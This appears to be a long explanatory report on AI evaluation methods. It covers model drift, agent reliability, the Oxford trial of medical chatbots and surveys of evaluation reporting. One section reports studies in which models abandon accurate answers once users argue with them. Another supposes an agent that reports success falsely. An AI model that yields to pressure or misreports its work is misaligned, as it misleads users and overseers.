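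Chen and colleagues later revised the paper. With the marks removed, the June version scored 70% on the programs and the March version 52%, so the critics were right about that test. The result on prime numbers is less clear-cut. The revised test had 500 primes and 500 other numbers, and GPT-4 scored 84% in March and 51% in June. A model that always says "prime" would score 50%, so the March version must have been doing better than guessing. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the June version being less willing to follow an instruction to reason step by step, which would again be a change in behaviour.

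A test that separated the two would have had to give each version every chance to succeed:

1. Use a balanced set of questions, so that a fixed guess earns no more than 50%.
2. Remove formatting before marking the answer.
3. Try many prompts on each version, including worked examples and firm instructions to reason, and choose the best one for each version on a separate set of questions.
4. Compare the versions on new questions, each with its own best prompt.
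5. If a gap remains, train both versions briefly on a few examples of the task and test them again.

If the June version had caught up at step 3 or 5, it would have had the ability all along. If it hadn't, the evidence that it had lost the ability would have been stronger but not conclusive, because the researchers might have missed a prompt that worked. Outsiders could have done the first four steps through the API, but for the fifth they would need a company to let them train its model.

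Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change in behaviour can do harm. If a business's software copied GPT-4's code straight into a program, it would have broken in June, regardless of what the model could still do. The original 10% was the right figure for that business, but it was a mistake to read it as evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

### Agents that have to finish a job

Reliability matters more when a model takes actions instead of only answering questions. An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as looking up a customer's order, checking the returns policy and issuing a refund. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, it will finish only about 82% of 20-step jobs correctly (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better.

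*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test with simulated customers, made repeated success a standard measure for agents. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single try. On the retail tasks, its chance of succeeding on all eight tries at a task was below 25%.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject with a Princeton group in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The group argues that a single success rate hides most of what a user needs to know, and proposes twelve measures under four headings:

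- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, and whether it gets there by similar steps and at a similar cost.
- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the instructions or one of its tools fails.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- **Safety:** whether it keeps to its limits, and how much damage its failures do.

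Two agents that each fail one job in ten could fail in very different ways. One might fail only on a particular kind of refund and flag those cases as uncertain. The other might fail on any job, report success, and occasionally refund the wrong customer. A shop could work around the first agent's failures by sending that kind of refund to a person.

The group tested 14 models on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved only slightly, while success rates had risen much more. The tests covered models available by early 2026, and the newest agents may do better. The headings are also debatable. Many engineers would treat safety as a separate matter, since an agent can be reliable at doing something harmful. And a different route to the same correct refund may matter only to the person who has to audit it.

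### When the user argues back

All these tests repeat a question in a new chat or restart a task, but in a real conversation the user may insist that a correct answer is wrong. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which every model tested abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users disputed them.

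The word "eventually" in that headline matters because a tester who keeps challenging a model could make almost any model fail. If each challenge has a one-in-ten chance of making a model give way, the chance that it has done so is 65% after ten challenges and 88% after twenty. The share of answers that survive one, two and three challenges would be a more useful result, since few users will argue the same point twenty times.

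Results varied more among an older group of models. The University of Arizona's *Study* describes research, published in *Scientific Reports*, that tested seven models in long conversations containing repeated false statements or increasingly argumentative prompts. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the falsehoods and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely. All seven did worse on obscure topics. Some accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again, so the final answer a user got depended on when the conversation stopped.

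DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable model, mostly because it tended to reply sarcastically and the researchers couldn't reliably interpret sarcasm. Its ranking may therefore reflect how the researchers marked its replies more than how persuadable it was. Marvin Slepian, the senior author, said the same flaws had remained through three years of work, but the models tested are too old to show whether today's products still have them.

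Users want a model to change its answer when the first one is wrong. In the Arizona research, four of the seven models corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. A model that gives way to every user would also correct every error, so a test should include both users who are right and users who are wrong, and measure the difference between how often the model yields to each.

### Wrong 86% of the time

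Reliability figures are easy to misreport because disagreement can be mistaken for error. In September 2026 a startup called Product.ai published a study of shopping advice from the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. It asked each of the eight versions 220 questions about products such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen, repeated each question five times, and collected 8,794 answers. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), 86% of the questions produced a repeatable factual conflict, meaning a contradiction over an easily checked detail.

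Cawley (2026), in *Study*, reported a study of AI shopping assistants on the technology site Tech.co under a headline saying that they "Are Wrong 86% of the Time". But the 86% is the share of questions that had a conflict, not the share of answers that were wrong, and each question had about 40 answers from eight services. Cawley's summary counts specifications that the services "couldn't agree on" as conflicts. So if seven services give the right battery life for a laptop and the eighth keeps giving the wrong one, the question has a conflict even though most of the answers are right.

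A rough calculation shows how much the two readings can differ. Suppose each service consistently gets some detail wrong on 22% of the questions, independently of the others. All eight would be right on 0.78⁸, or 14%, of the questions, and at least one service would contradict the rest on the other 86%. The study would then report the same headline figure even though each service is right on 78% of the questions. In practice the services probably share some mistakes, and the real error rate could be higher or lower. If all eight gave the same wrong price, their answers would not conflict.

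Other figures in the study are closer to what the headline was supposed to describe. Of 913 answers with a price that the researchers could verify, 85% matched the current listing. When a price was wrong, the median error was $300. The study's closest measure of reliability is how often a service contradicted itself when asked the same question again. The free version of Gemini did worst, at 29%.

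| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 86% of questions | Conflicts anywhere among about 40 answers from eight services |
| 97% of comparison questions | The same, for questions that set two products against each other |
| 29% for free Gemini | How often one service contradicted itself on a repeated question |
| 85% of 913 answers | Prices that matched the current listing |
| 14% for paid Perplexity, 56% for free Gemini | Costly errors, at the best and worst services |

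The rates of costly errors vary so much between services that a combined figure isn't much help to someone choosing between them. Claude's rate was 44% on the free version and 21% on the paid one, while Gemini's was 56% on the free version and 54% on the paid one.

Product.ai also has a commercial interest in the result, because its business is checking product claims against evidence, and shoppers who distrust general chatbots have more reason to want that. This doesn't make its counts wrong, and some are quite favourable to the chatbots. But outsiders would do well to rerun a sample of the 220 questions and count each service's wrong answers separately before using the 86%.

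## The trial of chatbots as medical advisers

The tests of accuracy and reliability described so far graded what chatbots wrote, but couldn't show whether people who read a good answer go on to make a good decision. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question, led from the University of Oxford. The researchers gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and assigned each person to use either one of three chatbots or their usual sources. When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and people without a chatbot did better than those with one.

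### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, including pneumonia, gallstones, hay fever and a bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they all agreed on where the patient should seek care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key. Each scenario also included irrelevant details about the patient's lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

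For each scenario, participants chose a level of care from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. They also named every medical condition that had influenced their choice. This second answer counted as correct if at least one condition matched the answer key, even if others were wrong.

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person completed up to two scenarios, and the trial continued until every group had produced 600 responses. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, which the public was most likely to use; Llama 3, which developers can download and adapt for medical products; and Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search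 engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

To test the models alone, the researchers gave each one the full text of every scenario and asked it the same two questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot mentioned one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
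| User named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean the control group's success rate was 76% higher. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, their odds would be 0.5. The control group's odds would then be 0.88, a success rate of 0.88 / 1.88, or 47%.

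Chatbot users chose the right level of care about as often as the control group. Across all four groups, people chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. With 600 responses in each group, the margin of error on the difference between one chatbot and the control group is about 6 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm.

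The choice of care probably matters more to a patient than the name of the condition, and the gap between models and users was much smaller on that choice. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time on average, and for Llama 3 the difference between the model and its users could have been due to chance. Part of the larger gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring, because a longer list is more likely to include a match and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

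Bean and colleagues say on their research group's website that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this claim for naming conditions but not for choosing care. The University of Oxford (2026) published a statement that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". That may have been true, but no group in the trial saw a physician.

### Where the information was lost

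The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points below what the models achieved alone. Users then left out many of the correct suggestions, which lowered the rate by at least another 34 points.

To see how this happened, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Several users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the chatbot's reply could be. One user seems to have held back information on purpose, to check the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

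The chatbots also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Two others focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line, although the participants were in Britain.

In the most worrying example, two people with the scenario about a bleed around the brain sent very similar messages, but one was told to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints part of the second conversation. The user described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache. Bean and colleagues treat the difference in advice as sensitivity to wording,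 though it could also be random variation.

Even when a chatbot mentioned the right condition, users had trouble recognising it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were correct. Of the conditions users wrote down, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if users had picked at random from the chatbots' suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

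Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, a column in *The BMJ*, aptly compares the results to drugs that work in a test tube but not in people. Salisbury also writes that chatbots dealing with real people reach the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases, but that is roughly how often the users named a relevant condition. The chatbots mentioned one about twice as often.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

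A cheaper test would be more attractive if it predicted the same result. The researchers tried two.

The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually passed, but their exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. This makes sense, because exam questions supply the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, which a worried user doesn't have.

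The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the difference in scores. The tinnitus scenario had only six exam questions, and the brain bleed scenario had ten. With six questions, one lucky guess raises a score by 17 percentage points, and random variation of that size would hide a modest correlation.

The second substitute was a simulated patient, GPT-4o instructed to play someone with no medical knowledge. The researchers gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three chatbots. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, both well above the human results. Their choices of care were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right care or all ten chose wrongly, whereas real people given the same combination made different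 choices from one another.

The simulation results also didn't reliably predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. When simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing care in one scenario than in another, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores were unrelated to those of real people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a study outside medicine, compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the τ-bench tasks. It found that more capable models did not necessarily imitate people more faithfully, and that the simulated users gave more positive feedback than the people did. If the same is true of simulated patients, a company that tested its medical chatbot only on them could overestimate both how well it works and how much people like it.

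### What random assignment adds, and what it costs

Suppose a benefits office finds that 70% of the people who used its chatbot filled in their claim correctly, compared with 50% of those who didn't. The chatbot may have helped, or people who are good with forms may have been more willing to try it. If the office randomly chooses who gets the chatbot, people who are good with forms will be split roughly evenly between the two groups. Any difference too large to be due to chance then comes from the chatbot.

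In the Oxford trial, participants who used chatbots had a success rate below 34.5%. The control group did better on the same scenarios, so the low rate can't be explained simply by the scenarios being too hard for people without medical training.

Dropouts can undo the benefit of random assignment, for example if people who find the chatbot frustrating leave and only those who like it remain. After the treatment stage began, between 25 and 30 people dropped out of each chatbot group and 20 dropped out of the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

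Paying 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900. The skilled work was a larger burden. The trial needed seven doctors with an average of 24 years' experience, three pilot studies, a public plan written in advance, and approval from a university ethics committee. A technical fault stopped the chatbots from replying to some people, and the researchers had to replace 98 participants. Collecting the responses took just under eight weeks, but the journal version came out in February 2026, nearly 16 months after the last response.

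A trial with real patients would be much harder to justify ethically, because partly correct advice about a brain bleed could kill someone. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios in part to avoid that risk.

### Old models, invented illnesses and small payments

The models were old by the time the journal published the trial, though heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* notes that they were current when the study began. Bean and colleagues reply that their results are a lower bound, and that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests but may not help users more. This reply is convincing for naming conditions, because the models alone already named the condition correctly 94.9% of the time. Even a perfect model could add only about 5 percentage points to that, so any large gain for users would have to come from better conversations. The reply is less convincing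 for choosing care, where the models alone were wrong 44% of the time.

The models also reached participants through an API, and a company's own app might have asked more questions or given more cautious advice.

Another objection is that nobody in the trial was ill. Real patients might describe their symptoms better, since they can feel where it hurts and can answer follow-up questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. Or they might do worse because they are frightened or in pain.

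Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports a study that avoids this objection but has other weaknesses. Physicians watched all 98 conversations and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. With a sample this small, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital. The results are encouraging for supervised use in a clinic, but because there was no comparison group, they can't show whether patients understood more than they would have without the chatbot.

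Researchers at Penn State had 34 staff and students write 212 prompts about real and imaginary health concerns, and nine physicians judged nearly 76% of the chatbots' answers accurate. The prompts were more natural than exam questions, but the physicians graded only the answers, not what the participants did with them.

Participants also had little reason to try hard for £2.25. Someone who wanted to finish quickly might have typed one vague sentence and copied down the first condition that appeared. Low effort could explain part of the gap between how the models performed alone and how people performed using them. It does not explain well why the control group did better, because those participants had no more at stake, unless careless use hurts results more with chatbots than with search engines.

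### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

The evidence on models from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, and most of it doesn't measure the same gap. The closest successor to the Oxford trial is a much larger one by Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China. According to AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, it enrolled 6,360 people and ran from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned participants to DeepSeek or a search engine, according to the trial summary reproduced by Syfrah. They planned to compare participants' answers with their first guesses, with the model's answers when used alone and with doctors' decisions. Recording first guesses improves on the Oxford design because it can show whether a chatbot leads people to abandon correct answers.

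Chatbots can help people who know what to ask. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a chatbot ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students have learned which symptoms matter and can recognise a plausible diagnosis, both of which the Oxford participants found difficult.

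Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the newest models, working alone, did better than older ones but were still weak at listing the possible explanations for a patient's symptoms.

Comparisons with the 2024 models are risky because the format of a test affects the score, as *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues. The Oxford team had to ask its models about conditions and care separately, because the models were less likely to keep to the multiple-choice format when asked both questions at once.

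A chatbot that asked better questions could reduce the first loss of information. Doctors already rely on asking patients questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors read the referral letter and took a history for 80 new patients, and for 66 of them reached the diagnosis that was eventually accepted. The paper criticizes most tests of medical chatbots for starting after someone has turned the patient's story into a tidy description.

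Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built a chatbot that asks for missing details before it answers. In a randomised comparison, people with their own health questions rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot, without knowing which one they were using. But laypeople's ratings are a weak guide to accuracy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences between three chatbots' medical answers, while ten people without medical training rated them all about equally well.

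People who use a 2026 chatbot therefore probably have a better-informed adviser than the Oxford participants did, but it is much less certain how much this improves their decisions.

### An audit of the answers alone

In April 2026, *BMJ Open* published an audit that graded chatbots' medical answers without involving users. HealthDay (2026) reports that Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots, covering cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers and found 49.6% problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

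Patient Safety Learning (2026) explains that the researchers chose subjects prone to misinformation and designed their prompts to push the chatbots towards it. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* makes the result sound like the error rate for ordinary questions. The result is useful for finding weak spots, such as a chatbot that recommends an unproven stem cell treatment, but it is little evidence of how often someone with a sore throat gets bad advice.

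The audit and the trial can also give opposite results for the same conversation. If a chatbot lists the right condition among three possibilities and the user picks a wrong one, an expert grading the text may approve it, but the conversation counts as a failure in the trial. The reverse can happen when a chatbot gives dangerous advice and the user ignores it. The Oxford participants often picked the wrong condition from the chatbot's list, which expert grading would not have revealed.

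An audit needs no participants, so researchers can repeat it much more easily than a trial when a new model comes out. Even so, the results of Tiller's audit were no more current than those of the Oxford trial. Tiller's team asked its questions in February 2025, 14 months before publication, and PsyPost lists the version of ChatGPT as 3.5, a 2022 model older than any in the trial.

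## The survey of who evaluates AI's social impacts

The broadcasters, Full Fact and the Oxford team each studied a handful of models closely. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked more broadly at who publishes evaluations of AI's social impacts and in how much detail. They read 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly papers and leaderboards by outsiders. On a scale from 0 to 3, the developers' reporting averaged 0.77 for detail and the outsiders' 2.64. The study came out in November 2025 and appeared in the 2026 proceedings of ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

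Outsiders probably do report in more detail, but the two averages exaggerate the difference, because the team treated silence differently for each group.

### Seven dimensions and a scale

The team took its seven dimensions from an earlier classification:

- **Bias, stereotypes and representational harm:** whether a model demeans or misrepresents a group, for example by always describing nurses as women.
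- **Sensitive content:** whether it produces hate speech, calls for violence or material that a particular culture finds offensive.
- **Disparate performance:** whether it works less well for some groups than for others.
- **Environmental costs:** the energy and other resources that training and running the model use, and the resulting carbon emissions.
- **Privacy and data protection:** whether it can leak personal or otherwise protected information.
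- **Financial costs:** what the developer spends on training, running and maintaining it.
- **Data and moderation labour:** the pay and working conditions of the people who label training data and screen out harmful material.

Bias and disparate performance are easy to confuse. The benefits chatbot shows bias if it treats claimants with foreign names as likely cheats, and disparate performance if it gives the wrong savings limit more often in Polish than in English.

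Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research did the scoring. The invented sentences in this table show what a developer would have to write about disparate performance to earn each score.

| Score | What earns it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or a general remark with no evaluation | "We want our model to work for everyone." |
| 1 | A vague mention of a check or a problem | "We check how our model performs in different languages." |
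| 2 | A concrete result or method, but too little detail to interpret it | "Our model answers 91% of benefits questions correctly in English and 78% in Polish." |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the evaluation and its limits | "We asked the same 500 housing benefit questions in both languages, and two bilingual advisers marked the answers against official guidance. The model got 91% right in English and 78% in Polish. We used no misspelt questions, so the gap may be wider in real use." |

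The rules for energy and money were slightly different. A developer could score 1 by stating which chips it used and how long they ran, since a reader could roughly estimate the energy use or cost from that, but it had to give an actual figure to score 2.

The scale measures only detail, so a developer that fully documents a terrible result gets a 3. One that writes "we did not test this" gets a 0, the same as a developer that doesn't mention the subject, even though it tells readers more. The volunteers never came across such an admission. Two people separately scored each item in a sample of 390, with different pairs for different items. The two scores matched 85% of the time, so the scale seems reasonably easy to apply.

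The survey was a project of the EvalEval Coalition, a research network hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI. Some members had worked on models in the survey. There is little sign of favouritism in the scores, where Hugging Face's models averaged 0.43 and EleutherAI's 0.61.

### What developers and outsiders cover

The averages in the third column follow from the study's quarterly figures.

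| Dimension | Release reports that scored 0 | Average score of the rest | Number of scores for outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 67% | 2.1 | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1.8 | 1,388 |
| Disparate performance | 65% | 2.0 | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 1.6 | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 1.6 | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 1.2 | 164 |
| Labour | 92% | 1.5 | 0 |

Outside evaluators mostly study what a model writes, and sensitive content accounts for half of their scores. The team found no outside evaluation of labour conditions, and only 8% of the developers' release reports mentioned them. Among the large developers, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. All three xAI models in the survey scored zero on everything.

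Developers now report much less about their models' environmental impact. The average score for this reporting was 1.71 for models released in 2022 and 0.23 for those released in the first nine months of 2025. The average score for reporting on bias fell from 0.94 to 0.57 over the same period. The survey includes only 17 models from 2022, and many of the later developers were new, so the averages could have fallen even if no company had changed its habits. But some companies did change, including Meta, which described its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, and only vaguely for its latest model in the survey.

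The trend for bias may already be reversing. The 11 models released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 1.09, the highest average since early 2023, though 11 models are too few to be sure.

### The reasons developers gave

The team also interviewed ten people in autumn 2025. The paper describes them as representatives of model developers, but its appendix lists only seven as working at companies or non-profits. Of the others, two worked at universities and one worked for a civil society organisation.

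Some of the reasons were commercial. An employee of one company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company played down bias in the current political climate. Another, asked about the environment, said companies "don't want to make themselves look bad" and so report nothing.

Other reasons were practical. One interviewee said that most of the dimensions have no meaningful tests and that designing new ones takes a lot of time. Another, at a non-profit, said that their organization lacked the staff. Developers report most often on sensitive content, perhaps because it is easier to define and measure and because business customers worry about a chatbot that embarrasses them.

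Better tests and more staff would help with the practical problems, but they would not change the incentives of a company that expects the result to look bad. Gaps in reporting on environmental costs seem to have mainly commercial causes, because developers were reporting these costs in 2022 and the methods are still available.

The interviews are better evidence of motives than of the decline in reporting, because the interviewers showed people the charts before asking them why reporting had changed. The team also recruited through its own contacts, and seven of the ten interviewees were based in the United States.

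### What only the developer knows

Anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it 10,000 questions and count the slurs in its answers, but they can't find out by questioning it how much electricity its training used or what the people who labelled its data earned.

For energy, an outsider needs the number of chips, their power, how long they ran and where. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10,000 chips that each drew 0.7 kilowatts for 1,000 hours:

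10,000 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 7 million kilowatt-hours.

The training run emitted 350 tonnes of carbon dioxide if the local grid emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 4,900 tonnes if it emits 700 grams. An outsider who knows everything except the location can therefore only narrow the emissions to a fourteenfold range. Even the developer may not know the location, since one interviewee said that some suppliers of computing power won't reveal a data centre's zip code. Outsiders can measure the energy needed to run a model whose weights are public, but they can't rerun its training to measure the energy that took.

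Labour is similar. A reporter could interview some of the people who label data, but would not know how many others did the same work, in which countries or for which model, and so could not tell whether her interviewees were typical.

More money for outside evaluators would therefore probably produce more studies of sensitive content and bias, where they already do most of the evaluation, and leave these gaps unfilled. Reuel and colleagues want policymakers to both support outside research and require disclosure from developers. They also suggest a secure public service where developers could report energy and computing use, which would make compliance cheaper for small developers.

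### How much of the gap is real

The team scored every developer's release report on all seven dimensions and gave it a zero for each one it left out. It found outside papers by searching for terms such as "stereotype", "toxic" and "carbon", and kept only peer-reviewed papers, though it also added leaderboards. A paper on stereotypes therefore got a score for bias but no zero for ignoring energy.

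The release reports received 1,302 scores, of which 873 were zeros. The published average of 0.77 seems to include reports that developers issued later, because the release reports alone average 0.56. Without the zeros, the average is

(0.56 × 1,302) / 429 = 1.70.

This reduces the gap with outsiders from 2.08 points to 0.94, so silence accounts for a little over half of it.

Omissions should still count in the scores, since a benefits office choosing a model learns nothing from a report that leaves out the subject. But a fair comparison would also count the models that outsiders haven't evaluated. One chart in the study comes close by giving outsiders a zero on any dimension where they have evaluated none of a developer's models. Their average falls to 1.66 for Anthropic's models, compared with Anthropic's own 0.51, and to 2.11 for Google's models, compared with Google's own 1.30. For EuroLLM,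 from a European consortium, outsiders score only 0.29 and the developer 0.71. Outsiders mostly study famous models, so users of little-known ones depend much more on what the developer reports.

The comparison is also fairer if it uses the evaluations that developers published after release, because these entered the survey only when they covered a dimension, as outside evaluations did. The study doesn't give their average score, but its totals imply about 2, which leaves a gap of roughly 0.6 points. Developers choose which subjects to follow up, so this average may overstate how well they report. It still reflects how they write up a proper evaluation better than the scores for launch documents, which have to cover everything at once.

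Peer review probably explains some of the remaining gap. A score of 3 requires a clear account of the method, which reviewers also ask for, and the team excluded papers that had not passed review. The outside average also gives extra weight to papers that test many models. The 231 sources with outside results produced 2,719 scores, or about 12 each, so one well-documented paper can add a dozen high scores to the average.

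Developers still score well below outside evaluators when the paper's statistical model accounts for differences between developers, countries and years. However, the model includes the zeros given when nothing was reported. The paper says that the disparity holds on all seven dimensions, but its table supports this for only six. For labour, the estimated difference is close to zero and extremely uncertain because there is no outside work to compare.

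A later project by some of the same researchers, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of selection by comparing cases in which a developer and an outsider both reported a result for the same model on the same test. In the 180 cases it found, the outsiders were again more open, giving on average 16.6% of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, while the developers gave none.

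### Effects on people and society

All seven dimensions describe a model or how it was made. The classification they come from has a second level for effects on people and society after release, such as changes in trust, inequality and the concentration of power. Reuel and colleagues left that level out because these effects depend on how a model is used, which its developer often doesn't know.

This is a sensible limit for a survey of release reports, but it makes the outsiders' score of 2.64 easy to misread, because outsiders could score 3 on every dimension without studying any users.

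### How outsiders document their own tests

Outside evaluators ask developers to document their models, and several groups have proposed that evaluators document their own work in a similar way. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) presents a form with six headings. Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout the form. The right-hand column shows how the form might look for the broadcasters' test of AI assistants.

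| Heading | What the evaluator records | The broadcasters' test |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Expertise and background | 271 journalists working for public broadcasters |
| What | What the test covers, its purpose, and when the findings will be out of date | How well the free versions of four assistants answered news questions in mid-2025 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 30 core questions, each asked once per assistant by each broadcaster; five criteria |
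| Access and resources | The kind of access, time, money and computing power | Black-box access through the public products, from 24 May to 10 June |
| Integrity | How the evaluators were chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest | The graders' employers publish the news that the assistants summarise, and one is suing OpenAI |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how to submit corrections | Project teams rechecked every significant issue, but had no similar check for missed faults |

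The completed form would list the main objection to the test, that the broadcasters had an interest in the result, next to the test's method. This objection was easy to miss in news coverage of the 45% figure.

Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 existing evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on each heading and principle. The seven reports from outsiders (METR, Apollo Research and government institutes) averaged 0.98, and the 13 from developers averaged 0.80. The gap is much smaller than in the survey of social impacts, and here the researchers scored every report against the same list. The sample is small and covers different subjects, so it can't correct the survey's figures, but it is another reason to doubt that outsiders document their work three times as well as developers do.

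Outsiders did worst on integrity, where all seven of their reports scored zero. Readers could not learn from these reports how the evaluators had been chosen or what they had been paid, and so could not tell whether the evaluators were independent. Three of the developers' reports, one from Cohere and two from Google, gave a little information on integrity, mostly about the people the companies had hired to take the same tests as the model.

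Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that completing an audit card takes time a small team may prefer to spend on testing, and that readers will find it hard to verify what an evaluator writes.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shorter form, which developers would mostly fill in themselves. It lists the languages tested and, for each score, the test, the measure and how the tester prompted the model. Outsiders have a section for their name, the risk they assessed, the result and a link to their report. The researchers completed the form for three models from public documents, and the outsiders' section was empty in all three. The developer of one model, Qwen3-4B, advertised training in 119 languages, but the researchers could find tests in only 63. They describe the format as preliminary and have not yet tested it with readers.

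The EvalEval Coalition designed its format for software to read. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe a file with five blocks of information:

1. **Source:** who produced the result, and whether they were the model's developer or a third party.
2. **Model:** which model they tested, and through which API or software.
3. **Settings:** how much randomness they allowed, for example, and how long an answer could be.
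4. **Results:** the scores, with their uncertainty and whether a high score is good or bad.
5. **Individual answers:** each question with the model's reply, if the evaluator wants to share them.

These details can change how a reader interprets a score. Different testers reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on the multiple-choice test MMLU because they used different testing software. The coalition's repository keeps both results and records how each tester got theirs, so readers can see why the scores differ.

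By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. These totals are a weaker sign of uptake than they seem, because contributors can automatically convert old leaderboards and test logs whose original testers may never have heard of the format. Conversion also can't restore details the testers left out, and 98% of the entries lacked a record of which service ran the model.

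There are some better signs of use for the Every Eval Ever reporting format. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, evaluators can send a result to Hugging Face so that it appears on the model's page, where people choosing a model are likely to see it. Developers of Drupal, a system for building websites, have proposed using the format for their own AI tests. By contrast, *Evaluation Cards* describes most forms for reporting evaluations as proposals that have not been put into practice.

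The shared records also show that results are rarely checked by a second party. *Evaluation Cards* draws on this repository and covers 49,865 combinations of model and test, of which 98.2% had results from only one party. In the 181 cases where it could compare scores from different organisations, 52% differed by more than its 5% threshold. Some of those differences may come from unrecorded settings, which can only be confirmed by running the test again.

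## Research on records of chatbot use

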